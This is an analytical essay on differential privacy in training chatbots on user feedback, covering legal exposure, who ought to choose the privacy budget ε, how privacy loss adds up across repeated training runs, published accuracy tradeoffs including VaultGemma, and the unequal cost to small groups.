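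Even if the company won those arguments, it would need an exemption to train on her health data. Her thumbs-down isn't explicit consent, because it expresses an opinion about a dose. The privacy budget of ε = 1 would help the company show that the finished model reveals little about her, but it wouldn't make the training lawful. If she complained, the French authority could fine the company and order it to remove her conversation. The Council's proposed amendment might strengthen the company's claim to a legitimate interest. But if a filter recognised her chat as medical, the proposed duty to delete it would prevent the company from keeping it for training.

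If Lena lives in Sacramento, the outcome is less certain. HIPAA doesn't apply, because she is using a consumer chatbot rather than one her clinic provides. The FTC could argue that the setting led her to believe training was off and that a sentence on a help page doesn't correct that impression. The company would reply that it had disclosed the rule. Lena's position is reasonably strong, because the FTC has long held that fine print can't correct a misleading main message. But she can't sue under the FTC Act herself and would depend on the Commission to act.

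California's requirement that uses of personal information fit consumers' expectations also supports her, and she could ask the company to delete the conversation. The act also lets her limit some uses of her health information, but only if a company uses it to infer characteristics about her, and this company would say that it only wants to improve its chatbot. If this kind of training had begun before 2026, the company would have to include it in a risk assessment by the end of 2027. The assessment would count ε = 1 as a safeguard without requiring anyone to agree that it was the right one.

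When Lena clicked, the company could have asked her clearly whether it could train on this conversation, including what she wrote about her health. If she had freely said yes, it would probably have had the consent it needed in Lyon, and the FTC would have had little to call deceptive in Sacramento. The company could then train on her conversation, and it would still be free to raise ε from 1 to 8 for the next group of users, as long as it didn't promise them otherwise and could defend the figure if an authority asked.

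## Deciding who decides

The law leaves the choice of ε largely to the company because the company holds the data, but holding the data doesn't justify that arrangement. Others also have a claim to decide, including the users, the people they write about, and the governments that represent both.

### Policy questions and statistical questions

In its explainer *Department of Commerce’s Order on Disclosure Avoidance (DAO 216-26)* (2026), the Data Foundation, a non-profit in Washington, divides the decisions behind any protected statistic into policy questions and statistical questions. Policy questions are about values: how much risk to confidentiality is acceptable, how much detail to give up for protection, who bears the risk and who benefits. Statistical questions are about technique, such as which method reaches a given level of protection with the least loss of usefulness. The group wants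 accountable policymakers to answer the policy questions openly and statisticians to answer the statistical ones.

Abowd and Schmutte (2018), in *An Economic Analysis of Privacy Protection and Statistical Accuracy as Social Choices*, describe a choice that is almost purely statistical. The Bureau of Economic Analysis calibrates the national accounts with business tables that the Census Bureau has already blurred for public release. If the analysts worked from the confidential figures and protected only the finished accounts, the accounts would be more accurate and the businesses better protected. Experts can make this choice because it requires no tradeoff between privacy and accuracy. Once such improvements run out, more privacy means less accuracy, and how much of each to choose becomes a question of values.

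The size of the budget is therefore a policy question. In *Differential Privacy*, written for the American Statistical Association's privacy committee, Snoke and Bowen (2019) called it "both a policy and social question". They expected "stakeholders who are able to bear responsibility" to answer it using a tradeoff curve supplied by statisticians, and added that the people in the data might have their own views. The Data Foundation cites them to support leaving the budget to accountable stakeholders. But Snoke and Bowen were predicting who would decide, and the stakeholders who can bear responsibility for a leak may not be the people it harms. The same committee later wanted agencies to seek more input from affected groups and individuals (*Protecting Privacy and Preserving the Value of Federal Statistics for Research*, Amstat News, 2025).

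The two kinds of question overlap more than the Data Foundation's lists suggest. The Data Foundation counts the allocation of a given privacy budget as statistical, but in the 2020 census the allocation helped determine which groups got accurate figures. The choice of accuracy measure raises the same difficulty. Two companies could run identical experiments but draw different curves and settle on different budgets, because one counts average user satisfaction and the other counts dangerous errors in medical answers. The unit of privacy, which also looks like a technical setting, determines whether the guarantee covers one conversation or a person's whole history.

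The Data Foundation acknowledges some of this, warning that value judgements tend to end up with the technical experts "who happen to be in the room" because nobody else recognises the choice as theirs to make. At an AI company, those experts are the engineers who train the model.

### An economic model of the choice

Abowd and Schmutte treat privacy and accuracy as competing uses of the same data. They define accuracy, I, as minus the expected squared error, so a perfect statistic scores zero. On a graph of accuracy against privacy loss, ε, a curve called the frontier shows the greatest accuracy that known methods can reach at each ε. The curve rises and then flattens because each further unit of ε adds less accuracy than the last. Known methods can't reach points above the curve, and points below it are wasteful because a better method would improve privacy or accuracy without reducing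 the other.

The frontier shows what is feasible, but choosing a point on it requires knowing what people want. In the model, person i loses k_i in wellbeing for each unit of ε and gains b_i for each unit of accuracy. The planner adds up everyone's gains and losses and picks the point where

dI/dε = k̄ / b̄,

where k̄ and b̄ are the averages. Below that ε, a slightly larger budget would benefit people more through accuracy than it would cost them in privacy. Above it, the extra cost would exceed the extra benefit.

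The planner has to add up everyone's preferences because privacy and accuracy are both public goods. Everyone in the data gets the same ε, and one reader's use of an accurate figure doesn't make it less accurate for the next. Abowd and Schmutte quote Dwork's 2008 remark that the choice of ε is "essentially a social question".

They illustrate the model with Title I, a federal programme that funds schools according to their number of disadvantaged students. Adding noise to those numbers protects the children but sends some of the money to the wrong districts. There are about 13,000 districts and 46 million school-age children, and the average squared spending per pupil is about 20 million. For k̄, Abowd and Schmutte use $1,400, roughly the average loss to a victim of identity theft who lost any money. The condition becomes

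4 × 13,000 / ε³ = η × 1,400 × 46/20,

where η is the weight on privacy relative to accuracy. With equal weights, ε is 2.52, and the typical error is about $2,500 per district, or 70 cents per student. If η is about 0.15, on the grounds that misallocated money affects the whole population, ε rises to 4.74 and the error falls to 38 cents. At ε = 0.1, a level some privacy advocates would favour, the error is about $18 per student. By the same equation, a planner would choose 0.1 only if she gave privacy about 16,000 times the weight of accuracy.

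These results depend heavily on k̄. Setting k̄ at $1,400 assumes that each unit of ε costs every child as much as an actual theft costs its victim, which seems far too high. On the other hand, the model lets the cost rise in proportion to ε, while the worst-case increase in harm is proportional to e^ε − 1. The two are close when ε is small, but when ε is 4.74, e^ε − 1 is about 24 times ε. Abowd and Schmutte offer the calculation only as an illustration. However, because ε depends on a cube root, an eightfold error in k̄ changes ε by only a factor of two.

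Nobody has measured either average, k̄ or b̄, for chat feedback. Most rated conversations are probably harmless, but a few could end a marriage or a career if exposed, so k̄ would hide the cases that matter most. Surveys record attitudes to privacy, but Abowd and Schmutte doubt that these predict how people respond to an actual change in risk. The value of accuracy, b̄, should count what a better answer is worth to the people who use the chatbot, which a company's revenue measures poorly. Even for official statistics, Abowd and Schmutte found virtually no evidence of the social value. A company can estimate the frontier by experiment, but whoever supplies k̄, b̄ and η decides the tradeoff.

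### Three problems with feedback data

The company gains from accuracy, while users bear most of the harm from a leak. In theory, though, a private firm can still protect privacy too much. *Suboptimal Provision of Privacy and Statistical Accuracy When They are Public Goods* (Abowd, Schmutte and colleagues, 2019) models a firm that buys the right to use people's data and sells statistics to the public, and proves that it would supply too little accuracy and too much privacy. The firm pays for each unit of privacy loss (ε), but it can charge only the customer who values accuracy most, because everybody else reads the published figures for free. By contrast, a chatbot company can charge every subscriber for a better model and usually pays nothing for ratings, so a larger ε costs it nothing apart from the risk of a fine or a scandal.

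Conversations also expose people who never consented. Cyffers draws on contextual integrity, a theory of privacy that distinguishes the sender of information from the person it concerns. A per-user privacy budget protects the sender. If 30 pupils each complain to a chatbot about the same teacher, and the company protects each pupil at ε = 1, the guarantee for facts about the teacher may be no better than ε = 30.

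Finally, one user's refusal barely changes the model, which a small ε guarantees by definition. If Anna withholds her ratings to protest a weak budget, the company hardly notices. She still benefits from other people's ratings, so she has a reason to refuse even if she thinks the budget is fair. If everyone refused, there would be no feedback to learn from.

### Engineers and executives

Only the company's engineers can draw the frontier, choose the training method and track the total budget. Cyffers makes the best argument for letting them set ε too. Her 2025 paper argues that research can now guide practitioners, so the difficulty of setting ε is no longer a fair objection to differential privacy. It says users don't have to understand a privacy measure, just as they don't have to work out how accurate a medical classifier should be, because experts do that for them. Cyffers also thinks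 the exact value of ε matters less than its order of magnitude and what the guarantee covers.

A company shouldn't delay protection until somebody finds a perfect ε. But differences within one order of magnitude matter, since ε = 1 stops a slight suspicion from becoming near-certainty and ε = 8 does not. The choice of what the guarantee covers also determines who is protected, which strengthens the case for involving other people. Dwork, Kohli and Mulligan found no clear consensus among practitioners on how to choose ε.

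One difficulty is that a company sets a single ε for everybody without knowing how it affects the risk to each person in its data. *Within-Dataset Disclosure Risk for Differential Privacy* (Zhu and Castro Fernandez, 2023) proposes an indicator that shows each person's risk under a given ε. This would help engineers explain the options, but somebody would still have to decide which risks are acceptable.

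Executives have a better claim to decide than engineers, because they answer for the company to regulators and shareholders. Privacy budgets also add up across products, so someone senior enough to overrule individual teams must control the total. But executives are paid to increase the gains from accuracy, and outsiders can't easily check their choices. Cyffers recounts that Apple advertised a budget of 1 for its first deployment of differential privacy but allowed 16 per day, which soon left users with very little protection.

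One remedy is to make the company pay users for the risk. In *Differential Privacy* (Hsu, Gaboardi and colleagues, 2014), a person joins a study only if the payment covers the added risk. If E is her expected loss from the relevant harms when she stays out, joining can raise it to at most e^ε × E, so a payment of (e^ε − 1) × E always covers the increase. Suppose, with invented numbers, that E is $10 because she has a one in 1,000 chance of losing $10,000. The company would then owe her about $1.05 at ε = 0.1 and $17.18 at ε = 1. For ten million such users, the totals would be $10.5 million and $172 million. At ε = 8 the formula gives more than $10,000, the most she could lose, so the guarantee no longer limits her loss.

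A company that owed such sums would look hard for ways to train well at a small ε. Hsu and colleagues found that a private study can cost less than an unprotected one, because the lower payments to each participant can save more than the extra participants cost. Someone must still decide which harms count, which they note isn't a purely technical question. They suggest that the law could settle it, as it settles liability for other harms. Executives can reasonably choose a privacy budget within limits that others have set, but they shouldn't decide how much their company owes for their mistakes.

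### Consent and personal budgets

Each user knows things about her conversations that no committee can know. A question about a lump may be a secret from her family or something she has already posted online. Asking for her consent also recognises that she is the one taking the risk. A personal privacy budget would let her choose how much risk to accept, instead of only yes or no. She might choose ε = 0.5 for stronger privacy while her neighbour accepts 4, and the company could honour her choice by shrinking her contribution further or using her conversations in fewer rounds of training.

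Few people could choose between ε = 0.5 and ε = 4 unaided, but the company could offer two or three levels and describe what an observer might learn at each. Protecting third parties is harder. A man who accepts ε = 4 for a conversation about his wife's depression accepts it for her too. Personal privacy budgets can also distort the model. If people with sensitive questions choose the strictest level, the model learns least from those who ask about illness, debt or abuse.

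Krehbiel (2019) points out in *Choosing Epsilon for Privacy as a Service* that a person's choice of privacy setting may itself be revealing. If people with a stigmatised illness tend to ask for more privacy, anyone who sees the settings could infer which users are more likely to have it. The company would have to protect the settings as carefully as the conversations.

Each user should still be able to keep her conversations out of training or choose stronger protection than the default. Refusing protects her even though it gives her no influence over the model. But her consent can't justify a weak default for everyone else, and a company can't treat millions of unchanged settings as evidence that its users approve of ε = 8.

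### Putting a price on ε, or a vote

Markets and elections combine many people's preferences into one result, and researchers have tried to adapt both to setting the privacy budget, ε. Krehbiel starts from AT&T's prices for fast internet service in Austin, which at launch were $70 a month, or $99 for customers who didn't want the company to use their browsing history for targeted advertising. Her system replaces this all-or-nothing offer with a single ε for all users, chosen to maximise the value they place on privacy minus the company's loss from inaccuracy. Users pay for the protection, and the company receives compensation.

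It is difficult to get users to say honestly how much they value privacy. They will exaggerate if privacy is free, and understate it if they must pay, hoping that others will pay for protection everyone shares. Krehbiel designs the payments so that each person does best by telling the truth. Earlier researchers had proved that no market could pay everyone enough, keep their valuations private and still produce useful statistics at a finite price, because there is no limit on how much someone might value privacy. She avoids this result by letting the protection of people's valuations vary with the ε that the system chooses.

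The mathematics is ingenious, but the market would give more weight to people with more money. An extra $29 a month matters much less to a surgeon than to a hospital porter whose diagnosis is just as private. The scheme also assumes that the company may use the data freely unless users pay it not to, and the people users write about can't bid at all. Prices could still help estimate k̄ if researchers allowed for differences in income.

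Voting avoids the problem of wealth. In *Epsilon Voting*, Kohli and Laskowski (2018) asked whether users could each submit an ε and have a rule combine them into one. They wanted a rule that responds to users, treats them alike, keeps their votes private and gives nobody a reason to lie. If users can have any preferences, the only rules that meet these conditions let at most one user affect the result, roughly like drawing a ballot at random.

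More rules work if preferences are single-peaked, meaning each user has a favourite ε and likes other values less the further they are from it in either direction. The median is then the natural choice. Suppose five users favour 0.1, 0.5, 1, 4 and 8. The median is 1, and the last user can't raise it by voting 80 instead of 8. If the rule took the average, the same lie would raise the result from 2.7 to 17.

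But preferences about ε may not be single-peaked. Somebody could sensibly rank ε = 1 first, no noise second and ε = 8 last, because ε = 8 guarantees almost no privacy and the noise may still make the model worse. The median also gives a person with a dangerous secret the same weight as one who asks about recipes. Kohli and Laskowski's results allow other cut-offs, such as the value that only a tenth of voters consider too weak, but someone must choose the cut-off before the vote. The vote again leaves out third parties unless the electorate includes more than users. A vote can show what users want once they understand the options, but it is a poor way to decide how much risk the most exposed people must accept.

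### Regulators and elected officials

A regulator can act for all users and third parties at once, without relying on individuals to refuse. It can also stop a company from gaining an advantage by protecting people less than its competitors do. Its simplest tool would be a cap on ε, which would set a minimum level of privacy. In a 2021 blog post, Jessica Hullman, a computer scientist at Northwestern University, noted that an organisation might be able to work out the ε it needs from a rule about the risk of reidentification. For example, a regulator might require that an observer who initially thinks there is a 1% chance that someone's conversation was in the training data can never raise that estimate above 5%. With δ = 0, ε could then be at most about 1.65.

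The calculation also shows that a single cap would be crude. At ε = 1.65, an observer's belief could rise from 10% to 37%. *What to Consider When Considering Differential Privacy for Policy* (Nanayakkara and Hullman, 2024) notes that people usually care about this final probability, while ε limits only the change. A regulator would therefore also have to choose a starting belief, and might want different caps for medical conversations and recipes.

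Companies could also comply with a cap without giving users the protection it was meant to guarantee. Cyffers warns that ε stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. In one of her examples, users' devices train on their own data and send noisy updates to a central server. With 10,000 participants, an ε of 100 against the server is roughly an ε of 1 against outsiders who see only the combined model. Both figures are correct, but the second requires users to trust the server. A cap would have to specify who the guarantee protects against, the unit of privacy, δ and the period it covers. Even a good cap may become the figure every company adopts, so the regulator should treat it as the weakest acceptable protection and leave room for stricter choices.

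Elected officials have the broadest authority to weigh privacy against other public goods, and voters can remove them. The 2026 Commerce order shows how they can misuse that authority. The Data Foundation, which takes no position on whether the order should stand, says that accountable officials may legitimately decide how much published figures may be altered. But the order bans methods without setting an acceptable level of risk. Banning a method cannot improve on the combinations of privacy and accuracy already available on Abowd and Schmutte's frontier. At best the agencies lose nothing, and APDU expects less privacy, less usable data or both. Officials who want more accuracy could instead ask for it and let statisticians find the best way to provide it.

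Governments also have an interest in the data. Abowd and Schmutte recall that during the Second World War the Census Bureau gave the Army small-area data for the internment of Japanese Americans, and gave the Secret Service individual records of those in Washington. People tell chatbots about their immigration status, politics and abortions, and an official who sets ε may work for the government they want to hide this information from.

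Legislators do better when they decide what kinds of data companies may collect, who is liable for a leak, and what a company must disclose. Decisions about what to collect come before any privacy budget. Nanayakkara and Hullman advise policymakers to be wary when a company uses differential privacy to justify unnecessary, invasive collection. In the Evidence Act, Congress told the White House budget office to set standards for rating the sensitivity of federal data, with public risk assessments to support each release. The Data Foundation reported in July 2026 that the office still hadn't issued the standards, so a law of this kind also needs a deadline.

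### Expert boards and panels of users

An independent board could examine the company's confidential experiments, check its frontier, confirm the accounting and turn a limit such as "from 1% to no more than 5%" into a privacy budget for a particular model. It could also keep up with retraining, which a legislature can't. If the company chose and paid the board's members, though, they would have a reason to side with it, so a regulator or an outside fund should appoint them. Independence wouldn't give the members special insight into how much privacy risk other people should bear for a better chatbot. A board that chose the level of risk itself would repeat the drift that the Data Foundation describes, even if its members were better qualified.

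A panel of users is better suited to that question. Its members would gain from a better model and suffer from a leak, so they would have to weigh accuracy against privacy, as Abowd and Schmutte's planner does. They would choose one privacy level for everybody, which removes the temptation to refuse and let others contribute. The panel should also include people who don't use the chatbot, because users write about them. It should include people from small groups too, because Northwestern IPR's *Differential Privacy’s Trade-Offs Matter for Policy Use* (2025) reports concerns that noise can affect small or marginalised populations most.

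A panel of twenty people has no mandate from millions of users, and a company could steer it by choosing the examples it sees. Its members might also underestimate a danger none of them has experienced. These are good reasons to set a legal cap on the ε the panel can choose and to have the independent board check the panel's briefing. They are weaker reasons to return the choice to the company, which has no mandate from its users either and has more to gain from a large ε. The panel has to decide how much more certain a stranger may become about somebody's private conversation in return for a stated improvement in the answers, and it can do that without understanding DP-SGD.

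The panel should therefore choose the acceptable level of risk, within any cap the law sets. A company can give the panel real power without waiting for legislation by committing in advance not to exceed the panel's limit. Executives could still choose a smaller ε, because doing so gives up some of the company's own gain to protect other people. If they think the limit would ruin the model, they should bring the panel the evidence and ask it to reconsider.

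| Party | Part of the decision it can defensibly hold | What it should leave to others |
|---|---|---|
| Company engineers | Drawing the frontier, choosing the method, accounting for the total budget | How much risk is acceptable |
| Company executives | Whether to use the data at all; a smaller ε than the limit; responsibility for the result | Raising the limit, or deciding which harms count |
| Each user | Refusing, or choosing stronger protection for her own data | The default for everyone, and consent for people she writes about |
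| Regulator | A cap on ε for each kind of data, with the unit of privacy, δ and period defined | The best point below the cap for a particular model |
| Elected officials | What companies may collect, who is liable, what they must disclose | The algorithm and the value of ε |
| Independent expert board | Checking the experiments and converting a risk limit into ε | The risk limit itself |
| Panel of users and others affected | The acceptable risk for a stated gain in accuracy, within the cap | The technical work, and each person's right to refuse |

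## Choosing what to protect and measuring what it costs

A panel can't set an acceptable level of risk until it knows what the guarantee covers and how much it reduces accuracy. Engineers have to provide this information, and the choices they make in doing so can matter more than the value of ε. For example, a guarantee with ε = 1 may mean that nobody can learn much about how Anna voted, or that nobody can learn much from anything she has ever typed.

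### A rating, a conversation or a user

| Unit of privacy | What the guarantee limits | What it leaves exposed |
|---|---|---|
| One rating | What anyone can learn about the vote | The whole conversation |
| One rated conversation | What anyone can learn from that conversation and its rating | Facts the user repeated in other conversations |
| Everything one user sent | What anyone can learn from all of that user's data together | Facts about her in other people's conversations, or in her second account |

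Lena gave a thumbs-down to an answer with the wrong dose of her multiple sclerosis drug. If the company protects only the rating, at ε = 0.5, an observer who had no idea how she voted could become at most 62% sure. But her vote is easy to guess, because the dose was wrong. The sensitive part is the conversation, which mentions her illness, her age and her clinic, and the company trains on that text with no privacy limit. A competitor that protected whole conversations at ε = 4 would do far more for Lena, even though its advertised ε would be eight times as large.

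Label privacy suits some data. Jiang and colleagues designed their method for cases in which the prompt is public, such as a Reddit post, and a model wrote both answers. The method also suits a company that pays annotators to compare answers to its own prompts, but not one that trains on what its users typed.

Protecting each conversation covers its text, but may not protect information that a user repeats across conversations. *How to DP-fy Your Data* (Ponomareva, Xu and colleagues, 2025), a guide written mostly by Google researchers, gives the example of a banking assistant whose users repeatedly mention the same account number in different conversations. A model can learn the number from the repetition even if no single conversation has much influence. When budgets add up across a user's conversations, δ grows even faster than ε. Under the rule stated by Zhao and colleagues, if ε is 1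 and δ is one in 100 million for each conversation, δ for eight conversations together is about one in 11,000.

The protected unit can also be smaller than a conversation. Google trained its language model VaultGemma under differential privacy from the start. *VaultGemma* (Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues, 2025) describes how the team cut and packed documents into sequences of 1,024 tokens (words or parts of words). The guarantee of ε = 2 applies to one sequence, so a long conversation treated this way would span several units. Some documents entered the training data up to seven times, and each copy counted separately, so a short document with seven copies has a weaker guarantee of about ε = 14.

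To protect everything a user sent, the company might keep at most ten rated conversations from each user, which would discard some data from its most active users. Matching conversations to users is never perfect, because people have second accounts or share one with a partner. Small errors weaken the protection without eliminating it. Ponomareva and colleagues note that someone with two accounts might have ε = 2 instead of 1. By the same arithmetic, if five relatives each discuss one person's illness, that person might have ε = 5.

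Ponomareva and colleagues advise protecting whole users, or larger groups, whenever possible. They accept smaller units, such as one user's data for one month, in some applications, particularly if the company also tests the result with realistic attacks. A hospital might want a guarantee covering all its patients as a group, but the best current methods need at least tens of thousands of units, and few companies have that many hospital customers.

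For chat feedback, the default should be to protect each user as a whole, because she suffers if the company's protection fails and she doesn't experience her conversations as separate risks. A company can also state a stronger guarantee for each conversation. It should say how it defines neighbouring datasets, because some developers compare the data with and without one record, while others replace the record with a different one. Ponomareva and colleagues consider the replacement version about twice as strong at the same ε, so two companies can both report ε = 2 per user and still offer different protection.

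### Twelve training runs in a year

Suppose a company retrains its model every month on the same ratings, with ε = 2 each time. By simple addition, the total after a year is 24, and e^24 is about 26 billion. A guarantee that loose gives no practical protection, though each monthly report would correctly list the budget as 2.

Simple addition overstates the loss, because it assumes that every run produces its most revealing result. A better-known formula, called advanced composition, makes things worse here. For k runs at ε, Ponomareva and colleagues give the total as

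√(2k ln(1/δ′)) · ε + kε(e^ε − 1),

where δ′ is a further allowance for failure. The formula helps when a procedure takes many small steps. For 12 runs at ε = 2, with δ′ at one in a million, it gives about 190.

Accounting methods designed for Gaussian noise do much better. They track how likely each possible result of a run is, including the revealing ones. Since the noise in each run is independent, 12 very revealing results in a row are extremely unlikely, and the strength of the combined evidence grows with the square root of the number of runs. If each run behaves like a single release with Gaussian noise, and δ is one in a million for each run and for the year, the total is about 8.

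That is much lower than 24, but a budget of 8 still guarantees very little privacy. To keep the year's total at 2, the company would have to train at about ε = 0.5 each month. If a company kept ratings for five years, as Anthropic may, and trained on them every month at ε = 2, the total would rise to 120 by addition, or about 22 by the tighter method.

The company can avoid much of this by adding noise once and reusing the result. With randomised response, it could flip each vote a single time, delete the original, and train any number of models on the flipped votes without further weakening the vote's privacy. Gao and Yang achieve the same for whole records by generating artificial comparisons under a fixed privacy budget. But every later model is trained on the same errors, whereas errors from fresh noise would vary from month to month.

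Another way is to use each month's ratings only for that month's model. Each conversation is then used in only one run, at ε = 2. But a user who rates answers every month still takes part in 12 runs, so her own total is the same as before, which is another reason to do the accounting by user.

### What recent experiments measured

Several teams published measurements in 2026. Jiang and colleagues tested PrivDPO, their private version of DPO, on pairs of answers, and Gao and Yang tested synthetic comparisons. In *Rank-Aware Differentially Private Release of Listwise Preferences for LLM Alignment*, Chen, Yu and colleagues worked with lists of eight ranked answers. In *Differential Privacy Protected Preference Alignment on Survey Derived Data*, Qi, Wang and Wang trained models to predict typical answers to the World Values Survey, an international questionnaire about beliefs and politics. Zhao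 and colleagues rewarded a model for solving problems that a program could check. In *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues studied whether private training makes models get facts wrong.

| Experiment | Model and data | What ε covers | Without noise | With noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and Yang, May | Pythia-2.8B; synthetic comparisons modelled on Anthropic's dialogue data | One prompt, both answers and the vote | 57.5% wins | 56.5% at ε = 2; 55.1% at ε = 0.5 |
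| Jiang and colleagues, August | Qwen2.5-3B; the same dialogue data, 161,000 pairs | One vote | 64.8% of preferences predicted | 63.6% at ε = 1; 59.4% at ε = 0.5 |
| Ramesh and colleagues, September | GPT-J 6B; 20,355 Wikipedia articles | 512 tokens of text | 37.7% of claims correct | 33.8% at ε = 16; 31.6% at ε = 8 |
| Chen and colleagues, October | Mistral-7B; 59,900 ranked lists | One answer's position in one list | 87.1% wins | 86.7% at ε = 3; 85.3% at ε = 1 |
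| Chen and colleagues, October | Qwen2-0.5B; the same lists | The same | 60.8% wins | 59.6% at ε = 3; 52.9% at ε = 1 |
| Qi and colleagues, October | Qwen3.5-9B; 1,500 survey prompts | One answer label | Average error of 9.2% of the scale | 8.9% at ε = 16 |
| Zhao and colleagues, October | Qwen2.5-1.5B; maths problems | One problem | Full gain from training | 85% of the gain at ε = 8 |

The scores in different rows aren't comparable because they use different baselines. Gao and Yang count wins against the answers people preferred in the original data. Chen and colleagues count wins against the same model before preference training, so 50% in their rows means the training produced no measured improvement.

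When Jiang and colleagues protected only the vote, at ε = 1, accuracy fell by between 1.2 and 2.7 percentage points across three models. The smallest loss is about the size of the variation they saw between repeated runs. When they protected the whole record with DP-SGD, accuracy fell from 64% to 55%, close to the 50% that guessing would achieve, and training took six times as long. That was at ε = 16, a budget so large that it guarantees almost no privacy. If the sensitive part of a company's data is its users' conversations, the first result doesn't show that the company can protect them with little loss of accuracy.

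The second result doesn't hold everywhere either. Gao and Yang also used DP-SGD on whole records, as a comparison for their own method. On Anthropic's dialogue data, the win rate fell only from 38.7% to 37.0% at ε = 2. On another dataset, with a larger model, it fell from 59.1% to 45.8% at ε = 4. The loss in performance depends so much on the data, the model and the details of training that a company has to measure it on its own system.

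Even then, the result depends on the comparison. Gao and Yang report that training on their synthetic data scored 56.5%, against 38.7% for non-private training on the real data. The improvement came from the synthetic answers, not from privacy. A capable language model wrote them, and they were often better than the original answers. In another test, with a different model writing the answers, synthetic data at ε = 4 scored 42.3%, against 59.1% for non-private training on real data. Their method still beat private training on real data when both used the same prompts or the same answer-writing model. Isolating the effect of the noise requires running the same procedure with and without it, which shows a loss of about one point at ε = 2.

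Their guarantee also has a weakness because they set δ to one divided by the number of records, when it should be well below that.

At a large ε, a method can match training without noise simply because it barely changes the data. Qi and colleagues found that randomised response did so at ε = 16, but they also calculate that, with four possible answers, it would change fewer than one of their 1,500 labels even at ε = 9. On a second set of opinion questions, the model's gain in similarity to people's real answers at ε = 1 was only about two-fifths of its gain without noise. At ε = 5, it achieved nearly the full gain. The protection may be weaker than the stated ε implies, because each survey question appeared in 20 rewordings with the same answer. If the team drew fresh noise for each rewording, as their description implies, the privacy budget for the underlying answer was 20 times ε.

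More capable models seem to tolerate noise better. Chen and colleagues tested a setup in which users' devices add the noise before sending anything to the company. At ε = 1, the small model kept about a quarter of its improvement from preference training, and the larger one kept about 95%. Jiang and colleagues likewise found that, at ε = 0.5, a model with 32 billion parameters was more accurate than one with three billion. Leading chatbots may therefore lose less than the table implies, although no experiment here tested one.

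How much performance a model appears to lose also depends on the measure. For one of Jiang and colleagues' models, accuracy at ε = 1 fell by less than three points, but the average strength of its preference for the better answer halved. More worryingly, Ramesh and colleagues found that privately trained models often did better on perplexity, a standard measure of how well a model predicts text, but still got more facts wrong. They tested this by having models write encyclopedia articles, then splitting each article into claims and checking them against the original. On AI topics that the model had never encountered, training at ε = 8 left it no more accurate than before it had seen the articles. Human reviewers found the same general pattern. Among the better articles, the share of claims that the source supported fell from 54% to 32% at ε = 16.

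This finding comes from encyclopedia articles rather than ratings, but it matters for feedback data. Users may like a fluent answer with an error they don't notice, so a company that measured only satisfaction could miss the main drawback of protecting privacy.

None of the experiments protects everything a user sent. Chen and colleagues calculate that ten lists from one user, each at ε = 1, add up to ε = 10 if only one answer changes position in each list. Their formula gives ε = 70 if the whole ranking can change. Jiang and colleagues and Qi and colleagues leave protecting all of a person's data to future work. Gao and Yang cite a method, AUP-RLHF, that protects all of one user's ratings but not the text. These results therefore don't directly show how much accuracy would be lost by protecting everything a user sent, which is the unit that suits chat feedback best.

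### VaultGemma

VaultGemma is the largest public test of the tradeoffs of applying privacy protection throughout a model's initial training. The model has one billion parameters, and Google drew its training data from 13 trillion tokens of mostly English text. Since the noise added at each training step has a fixed size, engineers can reduce its effect by combining more examples per step. The team used about 518,000 sequences per step and trained the model on 2,048 specialised chips.

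To measure the privacy benefit, the team gave the model the first 50 tokens of about a million passages from its training data and checked whether it continued them word for word or nearly so. It never did, whereas every ordinary Gemma model reproduced some passages.

The cost was also clear:

| Test | VaultGemma, ε = 2 | Gemma 3 1B, no privacy | GPT-2, 1.5 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA, general knowledge | 11.2% | 39.8% | 6.0% |
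| ARC-Easy, school science | 51.8% | 71.3% | 51.1% |
| HellaSwag, choosing a plausible continuation | 39.1% | 61.0% | 47.9% |
| SocialIQA, social situations | 46.2% | 49.3% | Not reported |

In announcing VaultGemma, Google Research put it level with ordinary models from roughly five years earlier. Privacy accounts for only part of that gap, because Gemma 3 is a newer design and VaultGemma used the data and training methods of Gemma 2. Ramesh and colleagues compared VaultGemma with a Gemma 2 model trained on the same mixture of data. On science topics, VaultGemma got 39.5% of facts right and the Gemma 2 model got 50.3%. That comparison isn't exact either, because the Gemma 2 model was twice as large. VaultGemma also did no better on those topics than GPT-2, which OpenAI released before the articles existed.

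The losses ranged from three points to nearly 29, a spread that an average over all the tests would hide. The largest loss was in general knowledge, probably because a model can learn how people behave from millions of passages, while an obscure fact may appear in only a few.

A company training on ratings wouldn't usually face losses of this size. It can start with a model that has already learned the language and most of the facts, then add noise only while training on feedback. Ramesh and colleagues found that this kind of private training did little damage to what the model had already learned. But it doesn't protect people whose information was in the earlier training data, so the company shouldn't call the model private without saying which data it means.

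### Why small groups pay the most

Suppose a company asks users whether they prefer a new style of answer, and opinion is evenly split. With 10,000 votes and no added noise, the 95% margin of error is about ±1.0 percentage points. With randomised response at ε = 1, it grows to ±2.1 points. The company can still detect any difference it is likely to care about.

Now suppose that 200 more votes come from speakers of a small language. Their margin of error is already ±6.9 points without noise, and at ε = 1 it is ±15. If 60% of them disliked the new style, the company couldn't distinguish that from an even split at ε = 1, and it might impose the change on them because most other users were content.

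Both margins come from the same formula. For an evenly split opinion, the margin is

1.96 × 0.5 / (√n × (2p − 1)),

where n is the number of votes and p is the probability that a report is true. At ε = 1, 2p − 1 is about 0.46, so every group's margin is 2.16 times as wide. The large group loses 1.1 points and the small one loses 8.1, because the same multiplier applies to a much larger starting error. To return to ±6.9 points at ε = 1, the company would need about 940 votes from the small group. It can easily find more English speakers, but it may already have asked everyone it can reach in the smaller language.

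At ε = 3, the small group's margin is only ±7.7 points, but those speakers would be giving up privacy to get the accuracy everyone else gets at ε = 1. An observer who had no idea how one of them voted could become 95% sure, compared with 73% at ε = 1. People in a small group are often easier to identify from other details as well, so they especially should not have to accept a weaker guarantee. The Census Bureau faced the same difficulty with villages and single blocks.

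If users trust the company with their true votes, it can get a more accurate result by counting them correctly and adding noise once to the total, instead of randomly flipping individual votes. With a standard form of noise at ε = 1, the random error is typically one or two votes. The margin for 200 speakers would then be about ±7.1 points, nearly the same as with no noise. The published result would protect each voter as before, but the company would hold the real votes, which could be stolen or obtained by court order. A panel should see the choice of where to add the noise, because it can matter more to a small group than a threefold change in ε.

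### Unequal losses in trained models

Like that last method, DP-SGD adds its noise centrally, but the problem of small numbers remains. The noise in a training step is the same size whoever supplied the data. If one example in 50 comes from speakers of a small language, anything the model could learn only from them has to stand out against noise set for the whole batch.

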